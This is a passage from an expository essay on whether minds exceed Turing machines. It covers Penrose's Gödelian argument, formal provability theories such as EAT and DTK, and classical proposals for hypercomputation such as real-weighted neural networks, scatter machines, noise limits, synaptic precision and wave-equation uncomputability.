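Penrose replies that a reasoner must limit the kinds of statement it claims to be certain about, and that his own argument counts only never-halts sentences. The logician Solomon Feferman had pointed out that *Shadows* uses the word "sound" in different senses, and Penrose agrees that he needs only the narrow one. His example is the system B, which gives the correct verdict on every never-halts sentence and asserts nothing else. B can trust itself because the troublesome sentence G is about B's beliefs, which no program can generate. G is therefore not a never-halts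 sentence, and B asserts nothing about it.

B is an oracle, as Penrose says, though he does not think this matters. It does matter for the dispute with mechanists, because the example shows only that a reasoner who already exceeds every Turing machine can coherently trust herself. If the reasoner is a Turing machine, "I do not believe G" means that a particular program never outputs G, so it is a never-halts sentence after all. But she can recognize this only if she knows which program she is. A machine that did not know which program it was might trust itself and stay consistent.

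The restriction also damages the "I am F" argument. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that it needs two principles: everything the mathematician can prove is true, and she can prove whatever the argument establishes. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles contradict each other if they cover all statements, including statements about what she can prove. They would then imply every statement, including that the mind is a machine.

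Limiting the principles to statements of arithmetic removes the contradiction, but two steps of the argument then fail. The first goes from the soundness of F to that of F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F". Whatever F′ proves, F proves in the form "if I am F, then …", so anyone who trusts F′ must trust F on statements of this form. In the second step, the mathematician concludes that if she is F, then G(F′) is true, and counts this conclusion among the things she can prove. The restricted principles do not apply to either step, because "I am F" is a statement about what mathematicians can prove, not about numbers. Penrose's restriction is narrower still, because statements that a computation never halts are only a small part of arithmetic.

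### What formal theories of provability leave open

Gödel told the philosopher Hao Wang that if somebody could resolve this kind of paradox, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner tests this claim by stating explicit principles about truth and provability and working out what follows from them.

Koellner begins with a system called EAT, which adds rules for truth, and for what an idealised mathematician can prove, to the usual axioms of arithmetic. She can prove every truth of pure logic, including truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Everything she can prove is true, and she may use this fact in her proofs. Chalmers's contradiction does not arise, because the grammar of EAT cannot form a sentence like G. Koellner idealises her this far for the benefit of Lucas and Penrose, since the more powerful the mathematician is, the easier it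 should be to show that she exceeds machines.

The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had worked out what EAT implies about three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what she can prove | Yes |
| She can prove that some Turing machine does so | Yes |
| There is a particular Turing machine of which she can prove this | No |

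The third claim fails because if she could prove that a particular machine matched her, she could also prove that it was consistent. The machine would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the mechanist needs only the first claim. In a 1967 reply to Lucas, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to tell which one, and Reinhardt's result confirms that this is coherent. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT, but the stronger conclusion that the mind is not a machine cannot be derived from EAT's principles alone.

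EAT cannot express the "I am F" argument, which applies truth and provability to statements that themselves mention truth and provability. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner therefore uses a stronger system, DTK, based on a theory of truth by Feferman. DTK allows such statements, but it guarantees the usual laws of truth only for those that count as "determinate". This restriction blocks the liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true". Gödel's disjunction is again provable in DTK, and Penrose's argument is invalid. DTK neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction, that the mind is not a machine or that there are arithmetical truths no human being could ever prove.

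Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend part of Penrose's argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. Koellner had rejected two steps because they apply the rules for truth and provability to indeterminate statements. Corradini and Galvan think both steps are legitimate if the statements are interpreted as being about arithmetic. They admit that the repaired argument still falls short, because some formal system might derive every arithmetical truth that people can know. If one does, the argument shows only that people also know some truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. In a later paper, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they conclude that under certain conditions humanly knowable mathematics must differ from what any given system proves. People might be able to know things that the system cannot prove,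 or the system might prove things that people cannot know. In the second case, people could not determine whether the system is consistent.

Results about DTK depend on its principles, and somebody may find better ones. Koellner reports that the two halves of the disjunction remain undecided when he strengthens the principles for provability, and he gives reasons to expect the same under any plausible change to the theory of truth. Stern found a consistent theory that implies that the mind is not a machine, or at least not one that uses ordinary logic, but he does not think it should persuade anybody. In that theory, neither the liar sentence nor its negation counts as true, so the statement "either the liar sentence or its negation" does not count as true either. Every formal system that uses ordinary logic proves this statement, but a mind that proves only truths cannot, so such a mind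 differs from all these systems. It differs by failing to prove something that they prove, whereas Lucas and Penrose argued that the mind can establish truths that machines cannot.

### The same argument against any oracle

Copeland objects that the argument proves too much. It works against every mechanism that consists of a program and an oracle, including those with oracles of intermediate degree. If the argument rules out Turing machines as models of the mind, it seems to rule out every mechanism that anyone could specify.

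This conclusion is strange but not contradictory, and some defenders of the argument can accept it. Gödel thought of the mind as something joined to the brain, and Lucas explained rational action by reasons instead of natural laws, so neither had to hold that some mechanism could match the mind.

The objection is much more serious for Penrose, because he wants physics to explain mathematical understanding. Suppose he is right that the collapse of superpositions in the brain follows an uncomputable rule. If physicists discovered the rule, they could describe a brain as a machine with that rule as its oracle, and the Gödelian argument would count against this model of the mind just as it does against a computer. Penrose could answer that mathematicians might not be able to know that the brain's procedure was sound. That would save his theory, but a defender of artificial intelligence can say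 the same about a Turing machine, and Penrose dismisses that defence as far-fetched. His evolutionary argument does not separate the two cases either. He may be right that natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand over a specialised skill at proving theorems, but a general capacity could also be an algorithm.

Copeland's objection therefore shows that the careful conclusion about knowably sound procedures has little to do with computation, since that conclusion holds for Turing machines and for machines with any oracle. The objection does not refute the conclusion, but it does refute the argument as a reason for preferring uncomputable physics to computable physics, because any reply that defends uncomputable physics against the argument also defends computable physics.

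The argument establishes only a limit on self-knowledge. If some Turing machine proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a mathematician can prove, and these are all true, then she cannot prove that the machine is sound. She might still learn that she is that machine, for example from a detailed study of her brain. Chalmers points out that this would not be inconsistent, because she would be using information from outside the machine's proof procedure. She would then have good evidence for a never-halts sentence that she could not prove.

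## Exact real-number quantities as a classical oracle

Penrose turned to quantum measurement because he found nothing uncomputable in classical physics. But classical physics describes lengths, masses and voltages with real numbers, and the digits of a single real number can encode the answers to infinitely many questions. If some quantity had the right digits and a machine could read them, that quantity would serve as a classical oracle, and a brain might contain one without relying on quantum effects.

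### A length that encodes which programs halt

A rod of exact length could serve as a halting oracle. If the programs that start on a blank tape are numbered, the rod's length in metres, written in binary, could have a 1 in place n after the point if program n halts and a 0 if it does not. For example, if programs 1, 3 and 7 halt while 2, 4, 5 and 6 run for ever, the length begins 0.1010001, so the rod is between 63.2 and 64.1 centimetres long. Anyone could then find out whether program n halts by measuring the rod to n binary places and reading the last digit. Another rod could store an oracle of any other degree, because an oracle with yes-or-no answers amounts to an infinite row of 0s and 1s.

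Each extra binary digit halves the permissible error. For a one-metre rod, the thirty-third digit corresponds to about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, and a rod made of atoms has no well-defined length much beyond that. The most precise measurements of any kind, comparisons between atomic clocks, reach about eighteen decimal digits, or sixty binary ones. Even thirty-three digits could settle which of the first eight billion programs halt, if they encoded the number that do. We could run all the programs in rotation until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. But any finite list of digits is computable, so only a quantity with infinitely many meaningful digits could let a machine compute more than a Turing machine can.

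Whyman (2016), in *Physical Computation, P/poly and P/log*, describes an idealised device that reads a number's binary digits by repeated doubling. If the number is 0.637, the first digit is 1 because the number is at least one half. Doubling gives 1.274, and the device drops the whole number to leave 0.274. This is less than one half, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.548, so the third digit is 1. Each doubling also doubles any error, and after twenty doublings an initial error of one part in a million is as large as the quantity itself.

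### Neural networks with real-valued weights

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag found that a simple kind of neural network could use such digits. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, sets out the model. A network has finitely many neurons, each with an activation between 0 and 1. At every step, neuron i updates its activation by the rule

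xᵢ(t + 1) = σ( Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

where the x's are the neurons' activations, the u's are the inputs, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, raises negative numbers to 0 and cuts larger numbers to 1.

A network's weights determine what it can compute. If they are all rational, the networks have exactly the power of Turing machines, and Siegelmann reports a universal network with 886 neurons. A neuron's activation serves as the tape. Siegelmann and Sontag store a row of bits as a number in base 4, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0. The row 1, 0, 1 becomes q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. To read the first bit, a neuron computes σ(4q − 2) = σ(1.4375) = 1. Another neuron removes that bit by computing 4q − 3 = 0.4375, the code for the remaining row 0, 1. Because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, there is always a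 gap between codes that start with different bits.

With real weights, the networks exceed Turing machines. A single irrational weight is enough if it has the right digits. *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis* (Beggs, Costa and colleagues, 2014) describes such a network, in which about eleven neurons read the weight digit by digit and about a thousand others do the rest of the computation. Given unlimited time, a network like this can decide any set of strings, because the weight can hold the answer for each string in a separate digit. But there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the network may have to read about that many digits to reach the one it needs. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore also studied what the networks can do in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. The problems the networks can solve in that time form a class called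 P/poly.

Bournez and Pouly (2018) point out in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* that most components of deep-learning systems are networks of this general type. But these networks run on digital computers with rounded weights, so they can't compute more than a Turing machine can.

### Advice and P/poly

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. P/poly is the class it can solve in polynomial time with advice, a string that depends only on the length of the input and is no longer than some fixed power of that length. Siegelmann explains why the advice can depend only on the input's length by imagining an all-knowing adviser. If the adviser could supply a different bit for each input, that bit could be the answer, and the machine could solve every yes-or-no problem. So all inputs of the same length, such as the 1,024 strings of ten bits,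 have to share one advice string.

P/poly contains undecidable problems because the advice doesn't have to be computable. In one such problem, every input is a string of 0s, and the answer for a string of n 0s is "yes" exactly if program n halts. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to solve the problem, but no Turing machine can solve it without advice.

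This is the halting problem in a very wasteful notation. In ordinary binary notation, 2ⁿ⁻¹ programs have n-bit numbers, and no polynomial-length advice lets a machine decide in polynomial time whether each of them halts. If it did, every computable problem would be in P/poly, because a machine can quickly rewrite any instance of a computable problem as a question about halting. But Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2018) note in *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms* that some computable problems lie outside P/poly. P/poly therefore includes some problems that no Turing machine can solve, while omitting some that a Turing machine can solve slowly.

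In Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, the digits of the weight encode the advice. The networks cannot go beyond P/poly in polynomial time because of a theorem that Siegelmann summarises as "linear precision suffices". The result after q steps depends only on a number of digits proportional to q, so a Turing machine that receives those digits as advice can imitate the network.

### A cannon and a wedge

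The model takes the networks' weights as given, so it does not explain how a machine would measure a physical quantity. *On the Complexity of Measurement in Classical Physics* (Beggs, Costa and colleagues, 2008) studies a thought experiment in Newtonian mechanics called the scatter machine. A Turing machine moves a cannon along a track marked from 0 to 1 and fires a point particle at 10 metres per second towards the tip of a rigid wedge. The wedge's sides slope at 45 degrees to the line of fire. Within a second, the particle bounces into a box on the left if the cannon is to the left of the tip, or into a box on the right if the cannon is to the right.

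The tip's position is the stored number, and the machine finds it by bisection, aiming each shot at the middle of the remaining interval. With the tip at 0.637, the first seven shots go as follows.

| Shot | Cannon at | Box | Tip lies between | Binary digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Left | 0.5 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Right | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Left | 0.625 and 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Right | 0.625 and 0.6875 | 0 |
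| 5 | 0.65625 | Right | 0.625 and 0.65625 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.640625 | Right | 0.625 and 0.640625 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.6328125 | Left | 0.6328125 and 0.640625 | 1 |

These are the digits of the rod in the earlier example. If the tip's position encodes suitable advice and the machine can place the cannon exactly, it can solve every problem in P/poly, and no others, in polynomial time. The same is true with unbounded precision, where the machine cannot place the cannon exactly but can make the error arbitrarily small.

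With fixed precision, the error never shrinks, and bisection soon stops working. Beggs and colleagues then use the error itself. Suppose the cannon aims at 0.5 but is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and the tip is at 0.5137. The cannon is left of the tip in 63.7 per cent of shots, so the share of particles in the left box estimates 0.637. The estimate improves only with the square root of the number of shots, so each further binary digit takes four times as many. Ten digits take about a million shots and twenty take about a trillion.

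In polynomial time, the machine can therefore read only a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This gives it the power of a smaller class, BPP//log\*. "BPP" means that the machine may toss coins and that its probability of error must stay below a fixed bound less than one half. "Log\*" means that the advice has logarithmic length and that advice for longer inputs extends advice for shorter ones. Even this class contains undecidable problems. For example, a string of 2ᵏ 0s can stand for the question of whether program k halts. The logarithm of the input's length is then k, and k digits are enough to hold the answers for the first k programs.

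The fixed-precision result is less realistic than it sounds, because it needs errors that are spread perfectly evenly over an interval whose ends never move. If the distribution is off by one part in a thousand, the count settles on a number that is wrong from about the tenth digit onwards, however many shots the machine fires. So although the cannon can be inexact, the probability of a left-hand bounce must be exact to infinitely many digits. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory at UMass Amherst, describes a network with only rational weights that exceeds Turing machines in the same way, by using a coin whose bias is a real number.

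### When each digit takes twice as long

The sharp wedge is also unusually fast, since every shot takes a second however close the cannon is to the tip. In *Limits to measurement*, Beggs and colleagues instead measure an unknown mass μ by firing a test mass m at it. A lighter test mass bounces back and a heavier one carries on forwards. The experimenter waits for it to pass a flag one metre away on either side, which at an initial speed u takes

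t = (1/u) · |(m + μ) / (m − μ)|

When the two masses are nearly equal, the test particle ends up almost at a standstill. If the unknown mass is 0.637 kilograms and u is one metre per second, a test mass of 0.5 kilograms takes about 8 seconds to reach a flag. One of 0.625 kilograms takes 105 seconds, and the eighth step of the bisection takes 75 minutes. A test mass that matches the unknown one to thirty binary places takes over forty years, and one that matches it to sixty places takes more than three times the age of the universe.

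A program that runs the experiment also has to decide how long to wait before giving up. Beggs and colleagues prove that for uncountably many masses, no such program can determine more than finitely many digits, even with unlimited time. Each of these masses is so close to certain test masses that the program gives up too early, whatever waiting schedule it follows.

In the 2014 paper, Beggs and colleagues analyse a balance that tips more slowly the closer the two masses are to being equal. They compare exact, unbounded and fixed precision when the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of digits.

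| Apparatus | Exact | Unbounded | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp wedge, one second per shot | P/poly | P/poly | BPP//log\* |
| Balance, exponential waiting time | P/log\* | BPP//log\* | BPP//log\* |

They conjecture that every reasonable physical measurement takes exponential time, and that no device combining digital and analogue parts can compute more than BPP//log\* in polynomial time. Siegelmann had proposed P/poly as the corresponding limit for analogue devices. This lower limit would make a classical oracle much slower to consult, but the oracle would still exceed Turing's limit.

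### Where the uncomputability comes from

All these machines get their extra power from a single number, which Davis thought made the results trivial. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, an email to a logicians' mailing list, Davis (2002) calls Siegelmann's work "quite misleading" and objects, "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." Computable real weights, such as π/4, give the networks no more power than fractions do.

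The mathematics supports his argument. Beggs and colleagues agree that a scatter machine whose wedge is at a computable position can compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot. They also show that the uncomputability can come from another part of the apparatus. For a machine that uses a balance, they set the unknown mass to exactly one half, so that it supplies no uncomputable information, and let the waiting times follow an uncomputable pattern. The machine can then solve every problem in P/poly in polynomial time. If it has to count out the waiting times itself, it can solve only the problems in P, which a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time without a balance.

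Siegelmann replies that nature may supply the number. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses and of the gravitational constant, whether or not anybody can measure them. There are also far more uncomputable real numbers than computable ones. If lengths and masses are real numbers, and nature does not favour the computable ones, uncomputable quantities are everywhere and nobody has to supply them. A contributor to the discussion of the philosophy blog post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) warns sceptics that defining "observable" so that uncomputable inputs cannot occur excludes hypercomputation by definition, without showing anything about physics.

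I think this reply meets Davis's objection only halfway.

The quantity must be uncomputable, and its digits must also encode the answers to some particular problem. The logician Gerald Sacks proved in 1963 that for any fixed uncomputable problem, a real number chosen at random has probability zero of being an oracle that solves it. The length of a random rod, like an endless series of coin tosses, is therefore uncomputable but doesn't help solve the halting problem.

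Beggs, Costa and Tucker, in *Unifying science through computation*, consider a constant of nature whose digits record which programs halt. They do not believe that such a constant exists, and they say that even if it did, nobody could use it for hypercomputation without some reason why it should have that value. Siegelmann suggests that a network might learn the digits of its weights, one for each step of the computation. This leaves open where the teacher would get them, because a network that learns by a computable rule from computable data ends up with computable weights.

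Davis also complained that infinite precision "has no relation to the physics of serious working physicists". Beggs and colleagues answer that a Turing machine is an idealisation too, since nobody can build an unlimited tape. A perfectly sharp wedge is harder to justify, though, because an engineer can always add tape, as with the laptop's memory, but can't make a wedge sharper than its atoms allow. Beggs and colleagues had accepted in 2008 that such a wedge seems to contradict atomic theory, and that the scatter machine is therefore no counterexample to the physical Church–Turing thesis.

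### What noise does to the extra power

Noise disturbs every part of a real device. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that arbitrarily small amounts of analogue noise reduce analogue machines to finite automata, which have a fixed, finite number of states. The theorem assumes that the machine works in discrete steps, that its values stay within a bounded range, that the noise spreads them continuously, and that right answers are more probable than wrong ones by a definite margin. Two internal states that are very close together then lead to almost the same distribution of later states, so the machine cannot use the difference between them. Because the range is bounded, only finitely many states remain distinguishable.

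Noise is even more destructive when it can carry a value across a large part of its range, as bell-curve noise can. Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize* that networks with this kind of noise cannot do everything that finite automata do. Apart from finitely many short inputs, they can respond only to the last few symbols, so they cannot tell whether a long row of 1s has an even number of them, which was the first task in Ord's survey. At each step, the noise has some chance of erasing the effect of everything earlier. If that chance is one in a hundred, a symbol's influence falls below one in ten thousand within a thousand steps.

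Siegelmann accepts that the type of noise determines a noisy analogue machine's computational power. In *On probabilistic analog automata* (2003), Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann extended the earlier results and found that "under very mild conditions" noisy analogue machines recognise only the languages that finite automata can.

These theorems are compatible with the fixed-precision scatter machine because only its cannon is noisy. The Turing machine that counts the shots has an unlimited tape and always counts correctly, so it can average out the cannon's errors. Similarly, Siegelmann's biased coin gives the neurons 0s and 1s that are free of noise. In Maass and Orponen's machines, the noise also disturbs whatever does the counting, so no part of the machine can reliably keep a growing total.

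A person with pencil and paper has noisy neurons but fairly reliable storage, so the noise theorems do not rule out her using a fixed-precision oracle. She could in principle estimate the probability that one of her synapses responds to a signal, but this would help her only if that probability were a fixed number with infinitely many meaningful digits.

### Whether physical quantities have infinitely many digits

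The physicist Nicolas Gisin denies that any physical quantity has an exact real-number value. He argues that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information, a premise that the Bekenstein bound supports. Since a typical real number contains an infinite amount of information, he concludes that a particle's position cannot be a real number with all its digits already settled.

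In 2019 Gisin and Flavio Del Santo proposed an alternative version of classical physics in which only the first binary digits of a quantity are definite. Each later digit has a propensity, a rational probability of turning out to be 1, and beyond some point every propensity is exactly one half. As time passes, more digits take definite values by chance. Classical physics is then not deterministic, because a chaotic system's future depends on digits that are not yet definite. The far digits of the rod would be random when they appeared, so reading them would be equivalent to tossing a coin.

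No known experiment distinguishes this theory from the usual one, since nobody can measure the digits on which they differ. Someone who believes in exact real quantities can reject Gisin's premise. But his proposal shows that the success of classical mechanics is not evidence that physical quantities have infinitely many digits, because a version without them fits the same measurements.

### Synapses and neural noise

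Siegelmann offers her networks as a possible answer to Penrose, because they exceed Turing machines without quantum theory. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2006), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, treat networks with real weights as a plausible model of the brain but do not claim it is the correct one. In the brain, the closest thing to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another.

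In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues estimated how precisely the brain sets synaptic strengths. In a reconstruction of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, they looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same axon to the same dendrite and so had received the same signals. The two synapses in each pair were nearly the same size, and size is closely related to strength. From the small differences, the team calculated that synapses have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits each. A 2024 analysis by Mohammad Samavat and colleagues, using a different statistical method, found 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse.

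These figures measure how reproducible synapses are, and they do not rule out an exact underlying strength. But the rest of the brain would have to read that strength through noise. Many hippocampal synapses release transmitter for fewer than half of the signals they receive. Heat alone makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the membrane's capacitance. For a capacitance of 100 picofarads at body temperature, this is about 6.5 microvolts. A neuron's voltage ranges over roughly 100 millivolts, so thermal noise leaves about 15,000 distinguishable levels, or 14 binary digits, and the random opening and closing of ion channels leaves fewer. In Siegelmann's networks, the number of digits that matter grows with the number of steps, so a long computation would soon depend on digits too small to distinguish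 from noise.

Averaging would not help much. If a synapse received ten signals a second, estimating its release probability to ten binary digits would take about a million signals, or 28 hours. Twenty digits would take about 3,000 years. Synapses change in size over hours and days, so the probability would change long before the measurement was finished.

The digits would also need a source. A human genome is a finite text of about three billion letters, so it could specify only finitely many digits of any synapse's strength. Natural selection could not favour the right digits where noise keeps them from affecting behaviour. Learning could supply more only if the learner's surroundings already contained the answers to an uncomputable problem in a form the senses could detect.

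## Uncomputable behaviour in Newtonian mechanics and classical waves

The classical oracles described so far all rely on an uncomputable number in the apparatus, such as a length or a synaptic strength. It would be more surprising if classical laws could turn computable starting conditions into uncomputable results. Nobody would then have to explain where the uncomputable number came from, and a brain that obeyed only classical physics might still exceed a Turing machine.

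### Determinism without computability

Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* describes a toy universe with such a law. A reader, klen, summarises it in a physics forum post in *computability in classical physics*. The state of the universe at each moment is a pair of whole numbers (m, n), and the next state depends on whether a fixed universal Turing machine halts on input m. If it halts, the next state is (m + 1, n). If it runs for ever, the next state is (n + 1, m). For example, if the machine halts on 5 but not on 6, the state (5, 2) leads to (6, 2) and then to (3, 6).

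This universe is deterministic, because every state has exactly one successor, and its law does not involve quantum theory. Yet no Turing machine can predict it. Anyone who could choose the starting state could use the universe as a halting oracle, because from (m, 0), with m at least 1, the second number stays at 0 if the machine halts on m and changes to m if it does not.

Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, distinguishes two senses of determinism. A theory is deterministic in a "metaphysical" sense if each starting state is compatible with only one history, and in a "computational" sense if some computing agent could work out that history. The toy universe is deterministic only in the metaphysical sense, at least if the agent is a Turing machine.

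Penrose's example proves that determinism does not imply computability, but it does not show where uncomputable behaviour might occur in nature, because he wrote the halting problem into its law and Newton's laws do not contain it.

### A mechanical switch that depends on an exact zero

da Costa and Doria (1991), in *Classical physics and Penrose's thesis*, gave the name "Penrose's thesis" to the claim that "Nature produces harnessable noncomputable processes, but none at the classical level." They suggested a partial counterexample from Hamiltonian mechanics, a form of classical mechanics in which a single function, usually the total energy, determines how a system moves. Gandy (1993), in *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines to Calculate Non-Computable Functions*, sets out the construction.

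1. For each program j, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution in whole numbers exactly if j halts.
2. In 1968 Daniel Richardson found a way to replace such equations with formulas whose variables can be any real numbers. He used the fact that the sine of πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number. His formula for j stays above 1 everywhere if j never halts, and drops to 1 or less somewhere if j halts.
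3. From this formula, da Costa and Doria obtain a function of one variable, B(t). It is zero everywhere if j never halts and has bumps if j halts.
4. They add up B(t) over all t from zero to infinity, with a damping factor that keeps the total finite. The total, K(j), is zero if j never halts and positive if j halts.
5. They use K(j) to switch between two mechanical systems, one for K(j) = 0 and another for K(j) > 0. Someone who watched the motion could tell whether j halts.

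Each system is integrable, which roughly means that mathematicians can solve its equations of motion. But no Turing machine can determine, for every j, which of the two systems corresponds to j.

The counterexample is only partial because the switch must respond to an exact zero. A Turing machine can calculate K(j) to any number of decimal places, but it may never determine whether K(j) is zero or just very small. Da Costa and Doria presented the device as a thought experiment and set aside what they called "the certainly formidable question of its implementation".

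Gandy argues that the difficulty is more than a matter of engineering. If j halts only after a very long time, the bumps in B(t) occur only at very large t, where the damping makes their contribution to K(j) tiny. An engineer would have to decide how far to continue the sum and how small a value of K(j) the switch must detect. Anyone who knew enough to make these decisions correctly could work out a limit on how long j could run before halting, then run j up to that limit without needing the device.

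In a mailing-list post that Drago (2012) quotes and answers in *Physical Theories and Hypercomputation*, Dmytro Taranovsky lists three ways a physical theory could allow hypercomputation. The theory could have uncomputable constants, uncomputable starting conditions, or a failure of continuity, where an arbitrarily small change in the starting state makes a large difference later. Taranovsky points out that physicists' theories are approximate, so predictions that depend on infinite precision apply a theory outside the range where anyone has tested it. Drago answers that even Newton's first law involves an exact zero, because it concerns bodies on which no force acts.

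### Waves that converge on a point

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a more natural example in 1981. They studied the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound in air, and constructed a wave whose shape is computable at the start but uncomputable one unit of time later. A shape is computable if a program can calculate the wave's displacement at any point to any requested accuracy.

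The uncomputability comes from focusing. Consider a wave that starts at rest, with a displacement f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a centre. If the wave travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the displacement at the centre at time t is

f(t) + t f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. The converging wave thus turns slopes into displacements, and a function can be computable even if its slope is not.

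Gandy describes such a function, based on a later book by Pour-El and Richards. A machine runs all programs in rotation and records the order in which they halt. If program j is the nth to halt, f has a small smooth step at 2⁻ʲ, less than 2⁻ⁿ high and with a slope of 4⁻ʲ at its middle. If j never halts, f is flat at 2⁻ʲ. Computing f to within a thousandth requires waiting only for the first ten programs to halt, because the later steps together add less than that. But computing the slope at 2⁻ʲ requires finding out whether j ever halts.

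Suppose program 3 is the thousandth to halt. The step is then at 1/8, with a slope of 1/64 and a width of only about 10⁻³⁰² units. In the converging wave, the step adds 1/512 to the displacement at the centre at time 1/8, for about 10⁻³⁰² units of time.

Penrose knew of the result in 1989 and discounted it because the starting shape is not smooth enough for a physically sensible field. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied more thoroughly in 2002, pointing out that a program can only supply approximations, so whether a wave is computable depends on how closeness between waves is defined. Pour-El and Richards had counted two waves as close if their displacements differed little everywhere. By this measure, the starting shapes with and without the step for program 3 are almost identical, but the waves they produce briefly differ by 1/512.

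Weihrauch and Zhong proved that a program can approximate a wave's later displacements if a program can approximate both the displacements and the slopes of the starting wave. They also proved that computable waves remain computable under a family of measures that includes one based on energy. The three measures give different results for the example above.

| Two waves count as close if | Starting wave | Later wave |
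|---|---|---|
| Their displacements differ little everywhere | Computable | Not computable |
| Their displacements and slopes differ little everywhere | Not computable | Not computable |
| The difference between them carries little energy | Computable | Computable |

An uncomputable wave develops from a computable one only by the first measure, which suits real apparatus badly. A detector needs energy to respond, and a pulse that lasts 10⁻³⁰² units of time delivers almost none. Weihrauch and Zhong concluded that the effect probably cannot be used to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. Penrose observed in 2012 that mathematicians have not agreed on a single definition of computability for real numbers, and he was unsure how an exact definition would relate to physics, since every measurement has some error.

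The effect is even less likely to matter in a brain. Voltage spreading passively along a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, follows an equation much like the one for heat. Heat flow smooths out differences instead of focusing them, and Pour-El and Richards proved that computable starting temperatures lead to computable later ones.

*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell et al., 2008) derives an undecidable question from the heat equation. It defines starting temperatures by formulas like Richardson's and shows that no Turing machine can determine, for every such formula, whether the temperature at a given place and time is finite. But each starting temperature is already infinite wherever a certain function equals zero, and whether such a function has a zero is itself undecidable. The undecidability therefore comes from the description of the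 starting state, not from the flow of heat.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Classical mechanics might also allow a machine to run infinitely many steps of a program and then report the result. The mathematician Hermann Weyl discussed such an accelerating machine as early as 1927. Each step takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes one minute, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. The philosopher Oron Shagrir objects that the machine's rules determine its state at every moment before the two-minute mark, but not at the mark itself. For example, a lamp that the machine switches on and off at alternate steps would have no natural final state. A machine that raises a flag only if the program halts largely avoids this problem, because the flag goes up at most once and we need only assume that it then stays up.

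Moving parts are a more practical difficulty. If the head moves one centimetre at each step, takes a minute for the first step and halves the time for each later one, it would have to travel faster than light by step 42. Newtonian mechanics has no speed limit, but the head's kinetic energy quadruples at every step, so the machine would need infinite energy.

In 2001 the mathematician Brian Davies proposed a machine that shrinks as it accelerates. It works for a while on a problem, such as whether a program halts, then builds a smaller and faster copy of itself with more memory and passes on the unfinished work. Each copy does the same. If each copy is half as large as the last and takes half as long, its parts need not move any faster, and the infinite series fits into a finite space and a finite time. If a copy finds that the program halts, it sends a signal back up the series. Davies set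 his machine in a continuous Newtonian universe, where matter can be divided without limit, but in our universe the copies would soon have to be smaller than atoms.

Newtonian gravity can produce infinitely many events in a finite time without any machinery. In 1992 Zhihong Xia proved that five point masses can send one another to infinity in a finite time. Two pairs of bodies orbit in parallel planes, and a fifth body shuttles between them. At each visit it gains speed and drives the pairs further apart, and it completes infinitely many trips within the finite time. The energy comes from the members of each pair drawing ever closer together.

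Stannett (2008), in *The Computational Status of Physics*, explains that this works only because point masses can come arbitrarily close to each other and so release unlimited energy. Real stars and planets would collide first. He also considers the reverse process, which Newton's laws equally allow. A body could arrive from infinity within a finite time, although there would be no first moment at which it was present. Newtonian mechanics with point masses is therefore not even deterministic in Longley's metaphysical sense, because nothing in the earlier state of the universe determines whether such a body arrives.

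Xia's bodies do not compute anything, but in 2006 Warren Smith outlined a proof that no Turing machine can simulate every system of Newtonian point masses. He also found that simulation becomes possible under more realistic laws that include some relativistic effects. Taranovsky notes that physicists usually treat quantities that grow without limit as a sign that the theory no longer applies. Nobody can guarantee, though, that the replacement theory will have no breakdowns of its own.

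### How much precision an analogue machine needs

Gandy looked for a general reason why such devices fail. As described earlier, he challenged designers to determine which of the first J programs halt, without already knowing a limit on the programs' running times.

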